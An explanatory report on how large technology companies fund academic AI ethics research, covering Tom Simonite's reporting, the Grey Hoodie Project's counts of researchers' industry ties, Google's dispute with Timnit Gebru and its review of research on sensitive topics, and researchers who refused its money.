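# Tom Simonite on Big Tech funding of academic AI and AI ethics research

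## Simonite's reporting and how companies pay for AI research

Tom Simonite, a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for the magazine WIRED from 2017 to 2022, published "The Dark Side of Big Tech's Funding for AI Research" there in December 2020. Big Tech means the largest technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta (Facebook until 2021), though each study uses its own list. These companies sell AI systems and also spend large sums on university AI research. Some of that money goes to AI ethics research, which studies the social effects of AI, including bias, fairness, surveillance and accountability. Simonite's title points to the obvious question of whether scholars can independently criticise the companies that pay for their field.

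Simonite wrote and edited technology coverage for New Scientist, then became San Francisco bureau chief at MIT Technology Review. He joined WIRED in June 2017 and moved from writing about AI to editing the magazine's business stories in July 2022 (Roush, 2022, *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*). In June 2024, The Washington Post announced that it had hired him to edit its coverage of technology companies (Roush, 2024, *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*).

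Google came up often in his work. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), a digest of recent research and journalism, summarised two of his other WIRED articles, one on gaps in Google's ban on political autocomplete suggestions and one on Google's offer to help other organisations with the ethics of AI. (The digest itself had corporate backers, among them Boston Consulting Group's data science arm and the Royal Bank of Canada's AI laboratory.)

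This report relies on second-hand sources for Simonite's two main articles on this subject. It gives only the title, date and magazine of the December 2020 article, because searches found no independent account of its argument. The setting is better documented. That month Fortune (2020) reported from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that academics there were disturbed by Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had just left the company in a dispute over a paper. One workshop paper at the conference compared Big Tech's involvement in AI ethics with the tobacco industry's funding of bogus science on smoking.

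Simonite returned to Gebru's departure in a June 2021 feature, "What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru". The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Stochastic parrots*, recommended it as long but worth reading and noted its lengthy description of Google's odd internal review of the paper. The blogger found the paper so bland that Google's objection was hard to understand. He also warned that the feature seemed to rest mainly on the accounts of Gebru and her colleague Margaret Mitchell, so there might be more to say. A short notice in the arts and technology magazine HOLO, also titled *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, picked out a Google employee's remark that resistance to research grew as the work came closer to search and advertising. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites the feature to support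 its charge that Google tried to censor research critical of its own business. Language Log's caution applies there too, because citing the feature adds no new source.

The WIRED article "Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech", from October 2020, is easy to confuse with these two, but Simonite's colleague Will Knight wrote it.

### How company money reaches scholars

An industry tie is any funding, employment or collaboration that links a researcher to a company. The most familiar kind is direct funding, where a company gives a grant or award to a university faculty member. Williams (2019) used freedom of information requests for *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* and found that Oxford University had received at least £17 million from Google over about five years. Much of it paid for technical research, but Google and its sister company DeepMind also supported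 work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department that studies the social effects of the internet. Oxford confirmed that it had not turned down any funding offers from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft in those five years. Google said that it pays for specific pieces of research, does not try to influence what scholars write afterwards, and often funds people who publish things it disagrees with.

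Other companies made similar gifts. Facebook announced in January 2019 that it would give $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for a new AI ethics centre. Microsoft has contributed more than $500,000 in resources to the Michigan Institute for Data Science for research on responsible AI, according to USC's *Who's Shaping Tomorrow's AI Ethics?* (2025). The same article groups this with a $50 million donation to Bowdoin College from Reed Hastings of Netflix, but counting gifts from rich individuals as company gifts would overstate industry ties.

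Public agencies sometimes share the cost. In March 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, announced a joint programme on fairness in AI. Williams reports that each committed up to $10 million in research grants over three years. A supporter of such arrangements would say that the company's money doubles what the public can afford to spend on a neglected subject. The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler criticised company funding of this kind, arguing in Nature that a university gives up its central role when it takes a firm's money to study the moral and political implications of practices at the core of that firm's business.

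Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, described the Amazon programme as part of a wider corporate strategy in an article for The Intercept (2019). Ochigame distinguished three ways a government might treat a technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, or restrict and even ban its use. Research on making an algorithm fairer fits the first two, but it offers much less to someone who thinks nobody should deploy the algorithm at all. This objection is to the choice of research subject, so it would apply even if every funded study were honest and sound.

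Students receive company money as well. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a study of Big Tech money in academia by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla that first appeared in 2020, recorded separately whether a company had given a professor a grant, paid for any part of the professor's graduate education, or ever employed the professor. These distinctions are useful because a fellowship that ended fifteen years ago gives a company less influence over a scholar than a grant up for renewal next spring. Companies that sponsor the largest computer science conferences can also pay for student grants and prizes, and in return they get access to databases of attendees who are looking for jobs.

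Computer scientists publish much of their best work in conference proceedings, so conferences matter more in their field than in most. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, listed the sponsors of 25 leading conferences between 2019 and 2021. The ten sponsors that supported the most conferences included Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. The only frequent donor from outside industry was the National Science Foundation, which typically gave $15,000 to $25,000 at a time, while top corporate sponsors often gave more than $50,000. At the 2021 Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, a company giving that much received 34 benefits, including contact with attendees throughout the event.

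These figures do not fully support the word "controls" in the post's title. The post could not give totals for each company because conferences report amounts so unevenly. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, replied beneath the post that registration fees had covered the core costs of every such conference he had helped to run, and that sponsors' money went to extras organisers could cut, such as student travel. Another commenter pointed out that companies spend far more on hiring researchers than on sponsoring their conferences. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) found that earlier work on sponsorship came mostly from medicine and public health, and that few researchers had looked at the practice across a whole discipline.

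Hiring probably has the larger effect. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control* (2021) describes a growing number of ambitious scientists who had gone to work for technology giants full time or had taken a dual affiliation, holding university and company posts at once. Other academics have looser ties to companies, such as the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who sat on Google's short-lived AI ethics board in 2019 while advising Britain's data protection regulator. Young and colleagues observed in 2022 that technology firms paid the salaries of many of the organisers of FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

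Dietterich suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academically minded people may now set the companies' research agenda, whereas critics usually see this hiring as companies absorbing universities. He added that talk of control makes little sense for many technical problems, such as making systems more robust or more private, because universities, governments and companies want the same things. But he made an exception for research on power and the social effects of AI, which includes most of AI ethics. There, he thought academics must act as a counterweight to the profit motive.

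The last channel is access to computing power and data, which involves no payment. Researchers need both to train and study large AI systems, and few universities own enough of either. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) argues that this dependence lets companies decide what kind of research their academic partners will do. By refusing access, a company can prevent a critic from producing findings it would otherwise have to dispute.

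Companies can also provide both access and money, as in a 2021 study of Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics is not a technology giant, but the terms of the deal are unusually clear. According to Young and colleagues, the company let a team from Northeastern University examine source code and design details that such firms normally keep secret. It also funded the team, which agreed to limit its audit to specific criteria that the company supplied. Four of the resulting paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The paper called this a "cooperative audit" and presented it as a way for outsiders to examine the systems of willing companies. Young and colleagues treat it as a key example of conflicted research. Both descriptions are fair, because the academics could not have seen the code without the company's consent, and the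 company got a say in which faults they looked for in return.

### Conflict of interest, and three questions about it

A conflict of interest is a relationship that could make a person's judgment less reliable, whether or not it does. A judge whose sister is a party to a lawsuit has a conflict of interest even if the judge would have ruled impartially, and pointing this out doesn't accuse the judge of wrongdoing. Likewise, a professor with a Google grant has a conflict of interest even if the grant doesn't affect the professor's judgment, and saying so isn't an accusation.

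The usual remedy is disclosure, a published statement of an author's industry ties, but computer scientists have not agreed on what it should include. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that most scientists know they should declare direct payments and shares, but disagree over whether past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company's staff count as competing interests. A researcher could therefore rely on a company's data for a whole project and, in good faith, declare nothing. Critics of industry should also disclose their funding. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American pressure group, said it had identified 329 papers on policy matters of interest to Google that the company had in some way funded. It later emerged that the group had taken money from Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.

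Arguments about Big Tech's money often confuse three questions that require different evidence: who has ties to the companies, whether a company has interfered with research, and whether research with ties differs from research without them. The answers can differ widely, as the Oxford Internet Institute shows. In January 2017, Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt published an article arguing that European data law gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. According to Williams, the three then received a Google grant for work on auditing automated decisions. The institute said the grant had paid for an internal workshop at Google. DeepMind later funded a project that Wachter led.

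The ties existed but took some work to find. Williams identified two later papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on related subjects that did not acknowledge DeepMind's support, and the institute would not say how much Google's individual grants were worth. The same difficulty arises elsewhere. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) distinguishes ties that authors declare as competing interests, ties that a reader can find elsewhere in the paper, and ties that only a wider search reveals. Counting only the declared ties will miss the other two kinds.

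Williams reported no instance of Google or DeepMind changing any of the Oxford research. Establishing that a company has interfered requires a document or a witness, and a large number of grants is not enough. Nor does one proven case of suppression show how common suppression is.

It is harder to settle whether the money changed the research. The institute pointed out that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently written papers that acknowledged DeepMind's funding, criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. That is good evidence against the theory that funded scholars keep quiet, but weaker evidence against industrial selection, in which a company shifts a field by backing researchers whose methods or topics already suit it. Their work then grows relative to everyone else's without anyone changing their mind. Google's grant came after the 2017 article, so it cannot have influenced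 what the article said, but selection could still have played a part. Williams did not show that Google chose the Oxford group because its work already suited the company.

The tobacco industry is the standard precedent. As Young and colleagues recount, cigarette companies spent decades funding scientists whose interests posed no threat to them, such as those studying the role of heredity in cancer. Industry lawyers then cited the results as independent evidence of doubt about smoking. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that technology companies' funding similarly amplifies some voices at the expense of others, even if it doesn't change any scholar's work. Asking funded scholars whether anyone had pressured them would not detect this effect, because all of them could truthfully answer no. A test has to compare what researchers with and without company ties publish, and allow for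 the possibility that the two groups differed before any funding.

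## Counts of researchers with financial ties to technology companies

*The Grey Hoodie Project* contains the count that bears most directly on AI ethics research. Mohamed Abdalla, then a PhD student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla of Harvard Medical School searched the websites and CVs of 267 professors for financial ties to technology companies. These were all the research professors on the tenure track, excluding retirees, in the computer science departments at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

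The Abdallas looked for ties to 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. They settled the list by discussion and a vote among other people, and left out doubtful cases such as Oracle, Netflix and Disney. Including more companies could only have raised the number of researchers counted as having ties.

Their test for an AI ethics researcher was looser, requiring only one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 267 professors, 49 met it. The count can include a machine learning specialist who wrote a single paper on fairness, but it excludes most of the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who study AI full time, because they work in other departments.

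### How many professors had ties

The Abdallas could establish whether 149 professors had ever received direct funding from technology companies, and 77 (52%) had. Among the AI ethics researchers, 19 of 33 (58%) had. That share rises to 32 of 33 (97%) if student fellowships and past jobs are included.

The 97% figure counts ties from a researcher's whole career, including internships and consulting, so a professor who spent one summer at IBM as a student counts the same as one whose laboratory is funded by Google grants. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), Abdalla said he counted old ties to show how many people had spent time around Silicon Valley's ideas about ethics. He did not think that a Microsoft scholarship would change a professor's research twenty years later. The figure therefore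 measures exposure to those ideas and gives little information about who depends on company money now.

AI ethics researchers were also no more likely to have direct funding than other people who work on AI. Among all AI faculty with known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received it, the same share as among ethics researchers. Ethics researchers were more likely to have ties of any kind (97% against 88%), but in a group of 33 that difference is about three people. These figures do not show that companies were singling out ethics researchers for grants. They fit a simpler explanation, that companies fund computer scientists who work on AI, some of whom also write about ethics.

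Google was the most common source of direct funding, with 44 entries across the four departments. Microsoft had 25, Amazon 14, IBM and Facebook 13 each, and Nvidia 9. (The totals for Microsoft and IBM each differ by one from the sum of the four universities' figures.) The entries cover all computer science professors. Since 77 people account for the 118 entries, many of them must have had more than one award. The study doesn't give amounts, so a small prize counts the same as a grant that pays for a whole team.

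### What the missing information does

All these percentages leave out the professors marked "unknown", who had not published enough about themselves for the Abdallas to decide. For direct funding, that was 16 of the 49 AI ethics researchers and 118 of all 267 professors. The true share for the 49 must lie between two limits. If none of the 16 had direct funding, the share is 19 out of 49, or 39%. If all of them had it, the share is 35 out of 49, or 71%. The same calculation gives a wide range for every group:

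| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faculty, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| AI faculty, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| AI ethics faculty, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| All faculty, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% | 91% |
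| AI faculty, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% | 93% |
| AI ethics faculty, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% | 98% |

The professors recorded as "unknown" probably have company money less often than the others. One line about a Google award on an otherwise empty website is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires a full CV with no such award on it, so a professor with a bare website and no company money is recorded as "unknown". Leaving these people out pushes the published percentages up. The Abdallas also treated every published CV as complete, which pushes the percentages down because a professor who left an award off a CV counted as a "no". (The limits in the table depend on every recorded "yes" and "no" being correct.) Nobody knows which effect is larger.

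Mohamed Abdalla met the same problem in a later study of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) picked one author at random from each paper at the field's main 2022 conference, 681 people in all. They warned that people with many company ties might be either less or more willing to publish a CV. Another researcher then repeated the search for 20 of the authors. The two searches agreed 85% of the time on whether someone had company grants, but only 54% of the time on exactly which companies had given them. In most disagreements, one person had found an entry and the other had put "unknown", so some of the missing data depends on who does the search.

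In the later study, two thirds of the faculty with information online had received industry funding, but the share was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. All four universities in the Grey Hoodie study are rich North American institutions, so its percentages are a poor guide to European universities.

People often omit the words "with known funding" when they repeat the results. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Abdalla gave 52% as the share of all computer science faculty at the four universities, though the study had confirmed direct funding for only 29% of them. In December 2020, VentureBeat kept the qualification but reported the figure for faculty in general as nearly 60%, which is correct only for those who work on AI or its ethics.

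The study also contains a copying error. In its table of AI faculty with any tie, the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat the numbers for ethics faculty, so the four rows add up to 103 people, while the total line gives 135. The total is probably right, because the table on direct funding also lists 135 AI faculty. If so, the error affects only the breakdown by university and not the 88% figure.

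### Counting papers instead of people

The Abdallas also searched Nature and Science for commentary on AI ethics published after 2015, using five pairs of terms such as "machine learning" and "fairness". They found 17 position papers on the social effects of AI, 10 of which had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies. The Abdallas describe the 17 as all such papers "ever published", but a search limited to five pairs of terms and to papers published after 2015 cannot establish that.

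In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) collected 58,687 papers on language processing and sorted the authors' stated affiliations into companies and non-commercial institutions. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of the papers. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Of all the papers, only 2.68% had no authors from outside industry.

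Part of the rise could come from longer author lists. At the field's main conference, the average paper had about two authors in 2000 and five in 2024. If each author has a 10% chance of working for a company, a paper with two authors has a 19% chance of including at least one company author (1 − 0.9²), and a paper with five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). The share of papers with a company author would more than double even if companies employed the same proportion of researchers as before. The real effect is smaller, because people who work for the same company often write together.

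The choice of which companies to count matters just as much. Bosten and Kleinberg counted any business they could recognise and got 36% for 2022. Abdalla and colleagues counted only the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which excludes OpenAI, and got 14% for the same year. The two studies also used different collections of papers, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

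A count of affiliations also measures something different from what the Grey Hoodie study measured. A company employee's paper lists the company on its first page, but a professor with a Google grant normally lists only the university, so Bosten and Kleinberg would class that professor's papers as academic.

Acknowledgements can reveal some of those grants, but the studies that use them count papers rather than researchers. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, treat their figure of 10% of papers at leading AI conferences as a minimum, because authors sometimes forget or omit their funders. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) puts the share at roughly 15% to 20%, but only among papers by purely academic authors. It relies on a search for company names, which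 could also pick up thanks to someone at Google for reading a draft.

These percentages aren't directly comparable because they measure different kinds of ties. Imagine a department of ten professors who each publish two papers a year. Six of them once received a company award, so 60% of the professors have had direct funding. None of them writes with company employees, so 0% of the papers have an industry affiliation. Two have a current company grant and each mentions it in one paper, so 2 of the 20 papers, or 10%, acknowledge industry funding.

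### The tobacco analogy

The counts show that conflicts of interest are common among these professors. To argue that the conflicts do harm, the Abdallas identified four aims behind the tobacco industry's past spending on universities: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions and the events they hold, to influence the questions that individual scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics who could be useful. They looked for signs that technology companies' money could serve the same aims.

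The parallel with the tobacco industry is closest for public image. In 1954 tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to put people's health first, and set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 that body had provided more than $130 million for research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. The Abdallas compare it to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. The human rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change the companies' attitudes. The partnership's director told VentureBeat that changing the behaviour of such large companies takes time.

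The evidence on universities is weaker for technology companies than for tobacco companies. Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling cigarettes to a minor. For technology companies, the Abdallas mostly offer evidence that people with company ties are involved. Between 2015 and 2019, every ethics workshop but one at NeurIPS had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation, and the exception featured heads of AI at large banks. An employee on an organising committee may steer the discussion, but that is very different from a sponsor withdrawing its money as punishment.

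Tobacco lawyers refused to fund research proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. The Abdallas compare this to Google's review of its staff's papers on sensitive topics, and suggest that grants to outside academics may go through similar checks. They give no evidence that this happens.

The study's name adapts that of Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists, replacing the white coat with the computer scientist's grey hoodie. Its best evidence on sympathetic academics is the account of a former employee of Google's policy department, who described using a professor to influence policy. The former employee also disputed Google's denial, quoted in Will Knight's WIRED article, that its university partnerships had any such purpose. The study also cites the Oxford Internet Institute case, but does not mention the papers critical of industry that the institute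 pointed to in its defence.

Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents that made their intentions clear. Nothing comparable exists for technology companies, and the Abdallas write that they "cannot prove this claim" of deliberate influence. They argue that nobody has to intend the influence for it to occur. Abdalla told the Future of Life Institute that the people who award company grants tend to share their employer's outlook and prefer proposals that fit it, and that researchers who need money for jobs and promotion notice this and adjust their questions. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it, since it never compares what funded and unfunded professors wrote.

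The Abdallas concede several weaknesses in their tobacco analogy. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much easier to show that smoking killed someone than that an algorithm damaged a democracy. They also say they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers had been defensive about their own field. Provoking that reaction may persuade readers, but it isn't evidence, and the comparison is more useful as a list of things to look for.

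Some of those readers objected that peer review already protects research from funders. The Abdallas replied that medicine and public health also have peer review, but did not consider it enough protection against tobacco money. Their reply holds even without the comparison, because reviewers can check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data but cannot assess papers that were never written. Others told Abdalla that researchers know who pays them and can still criticise those companies. Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who was about to join Berkeley, answered a similar point at NeurIPS in 2020. According to VentureBeat, she said that one person might keep funding and research separate, but that a field in which many people take money from the same source would shift towards work that suits the funder.

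### Proposals for disclosure and independence

The Abdallas want every researcher to post all funding and past affiliations online, which would have removed most of the "unknown" cases from their own study. They also want universities to publish a position on whether companies should fund individual researchers. But they see disclosure as a way to point out the problem, and think that people who study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies. Abdalla suggested moving AI ethics out of computer science into its own department, as universities did with bioethics, and barring its members from any relationship with the companies.

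A ban that covered past financial ties to technology companies would exclude 32 of the 33 AI ethics researchers whose histories the study could establish. It would also exclude Abdalla, who had interned at Google and said he could not assume it had left him unaffected. A ban on current ties would be more practical, but the study did not count those separately. It would still make it harder for critics to examine companies' systems, which the Abdallas accept often requires a company's permission. They would solve this with laws that force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Abdalla also did not want to leave researchers to decide individually whether to take company money, since those who refused it would lose jobs and promotions to those who accepted it.

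Bosten and Kleinberg propose only that authors declare conflicts of interest in a short statement or checkbox when they submit a paper, and take no position on whether company ties are harmful. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language processing conferences, did not require such declarations, though the same researchers have to make them when they publish in academic journals. NeurIPS began requiring authors to state financial conflicts in 2020. A checkbox would take almost no effort to add, but researchers disagree about which ties count, so the form would have to list the ones authors must declare.

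## Incidents at Google and the researchers who refused its money

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in late 2020 had witnesses and produced documents, unlike the counts of financial ties. Gebru led the company's 12-person Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and had co-written a well-known study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. Simonite's June 2021 feature retold the dispute. *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, published by Platformer, prints in full an email from Gebru and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, so readers can check the main claims.

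### The paper on large language models

The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", reviewed the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Gebru wrote it with Google colleagues and with outsiders, including Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. Bender gave a draft to a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), which describes four risks:

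- Training the models uses a great deal of electricity. The benefits go mainly to wealthy organisations, while climate change does most harm to marginalised communities.
- The training data are too large for anyone to check properly, so racist and sexist language can end up in them.
- Work on ever larger models takes effort away from systems that might understand language, or that could learn from smaller and more carefully chosen data.
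- Fluent text misleads people, and machine translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. In 2017 Facebook's software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", which led to his arrest.

One of Google's own language models already helped to run its search engine, so the subject was close to the company's main business.

Gebru wrote in her email that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. The policy staff gave her no feedback for two months. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a Google Research vice-president, told the authors to retract the paper by 27 November. Nobody would tell Gebru who had objected, and her manager could only read the criticisms to her from a confidential document. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. She told MIT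 Technology Review that on the following Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or taken the authors' names off it.

Dean complained in his email that the authors shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Both accounts could be true, since Gebru may have told the policy staff early and sent the finished paper to the reviewers late. Dean also wrote that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, found this objection odd, because the company had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews.

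MIT Technology Review's reporter found that the draft had 128 references and did mention several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though it argued that these were not enough. Dean's complaint was about more recent work, which the draft might still have missed. But authors can add missing references, and Gebru says she kept asking what Google wanted them to change, so the complaint doesn't explain why Google ordered a retraction instead of a revision. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, accepted the paper in March 2021. That suggests it was good enough to publish, although Gebru had co-founded the conference and both she and Mitchell had roles on its programme committee.

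The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. Dean says she demanded the names of everyone consulted about the paper and their exact comments, and said she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. Gebru's email setting these conditions has not been published. By her account, reported by Data Center Dynamics, she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would otherwise resign after an appropriate time. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had fired her. In *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020), she says her managers cited a different message, in which she had told a staff mailing list that the company was giving only lip service to diversity.

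Google says it accepted her resignation and brought it forward. So both sides agree that she offered to leave if Google refused her conditions, and that Google ended her job sooner than she had proposed. Google does not deny the request to withdraw the paper, which matters more here than whether to call her departure a firing.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

Three weeks later, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reported, based on internal documents and interviews with staff, that since about June 2020 Google had asked its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects. These included face and sentiment analysis, race, gender, China, insurance, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in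 a negative light.

The best evidence comes from a paper on recommendation systems, the software that decides what YouTube and similar services show people, because Reuters could compare a draft with the published version. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. In the draft, the authors raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote instead that it can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google's products.

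The changes to the other papers were smaller. One paper softened a remark about mistakes made by Google Translate. Another found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and the authors kept the finding but cut a passage on how reproducing such material might break copyright and privacy law.

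Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three known cases are few by comparison, but they are a minimum, since Reuters could count only the cases it learned about. A rule that applies before research begins may also stop some projects from starting, and those leave no draft to compare. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this review. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that policy staff had "watered down" her team's results before, and that she had expected them to do so again.

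Mitchell was one of four staff researchers who told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with studies of technology's harms. Google fired her in February 2021. A spokeswoman told Times Higher Education that Mitchell had broken the company's code of conduct and security policies, in part by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had publicly supported Gebru and criticised Google's record on diversity. Google's stated grounds did not concern any paper, so her dismissal is weaker evidence of control over research than the order to retract, though colleagues could still have taken it as a warning.

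### What outside researchers did

Within days of Gebru's departure, VentureBeat (2020) reported that some researchers were refusing to review Google's AI papers. By late March 2021, nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people had signed a protest letter.

FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship around the beginning of March. Google had sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2018. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, told VentureBeat that keeping Google as a sponsor in 2021 would not be in the community's best interests. He said Gebru had no part in the decision. The suspension was limited, since Google's sister company DeepMind remained a sponsor and Google could apply again the next year on the same terms as anyone else.

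People at the conference disagreed about how far to go. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers and received 60 replies. One respondent wanted stricter disclosure of funding and fewer corporate researchers on the organising committee. Another said that some questions are difficult to ask inside a company. But one hoped the conference could find a way for industry to "meaningfully contribute", because it employs many good researchers. The response rate was 6.5% and the paper doesn't count how many people held each view, so the survey doesn't show which was more common. Gebru did not want companies to stop doing AI ethics research. She wanted more independent research alongside it and legal protection for whistleblowers, and she wanted conferences and universities to reconsider how much company money they took.

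Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario, also turned down money from Google. He had applied in November 2020 for a Google award of up to $60,000, partly because he admired the team Gebru and Mitchell were building. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN Business report, describes the award as having no strings attached. Google offered him the full amount in March 2021, and he declined it in solidarity with the two women and their colleagues. He said he could afford to decline because his department was well enough funded, but that many other researchers could not.

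A Google spokesperson said Stark was the first person to refuse one of the more than 6,500 grants the company had made over 15 years. That count of refusals excludes people who never apply. Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas at Austin, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could no longer accept its money. Larger conferences were slower to act. The president of the International Conference on Machine Learning said the conference was open to Google's sponsorship for 2021 while its organisers discussed future policy.

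On 10 May 2021, three groups that support under-represented researchers stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. In a joint statement, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and April Christina Curley, and said they considered Curley's departure a setback for recruiting Black engineers. They asked Google to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting. Like Stark, they objected mainly to how Google had treated its employees, and did not claim that its sponsorship had interfered with their own work.

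Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) about a year after leaving Google. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* reports that it received $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. DAIR still depends on donors, who may have interests of their own. If its research antagonised one of them, Gebru planned to seek money from other philanthropists. That would be easier than replacing an employer, but a small institute could still struggle if several foundations disliked the same work.

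### From employees to university researchers

None of these events shows that a university grant changed a finding. Google gave its orders to its own employees, whom it could fire if they refused. A professor with a Google award does not normally need Google's permission to publish. The language-model paper illustrates the difference because Google employees wrote it with a professor, Bender. She had tenure, so she could share the draft and talk to the press about it. She asked MIT Technology Review not to name the Google authors, for fear of repercussions.

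Stark's award is also evidence that Google doesn't simply apply its internal rules to its grants. The company told its own staff to consult lawyers and publicists before studying sentiment analysis. A few months later, it offered Stark, an outside critic, $60,000 to study how companies use AI to detect emotions. But the award doesn't rule out industrial selection, because we can't tell much from one award about the applications Google rejected.

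A company's control over its staff can affect outsiders who write with them. Bender did not work for Google, but a retraction would have withdrawn her paper too. Bosten and Kleinberg found that company employees help to write many language processing papers, so many academics may have co-authors who need an employer's approval. These academics also share the damage to a company's reputation. A Google employee asked Dean about outside researchers who planned to read the company's papers more sceptically, and they would doubt honest papers as well as edited ones.

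Fear of losing support is harder to detect. Bender worried that Google's actions would have "a chilling effect" on AI ethics research, but that was a prediction. If a scholar quietly drops a project to protect a grant, Reuters has nothing to compare. Fear did not stop some researchers from openly criticizing Google in 2021, but people with tenure or a well-funded department could do so at less risk than others.

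### Who may redact or delay a report in 2026

Similar questions now arise for outside groups that test AI systems for safety. Evaluators need permission from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, to examine their unreleased models and internal data. When METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Anthropic could likewise veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions.

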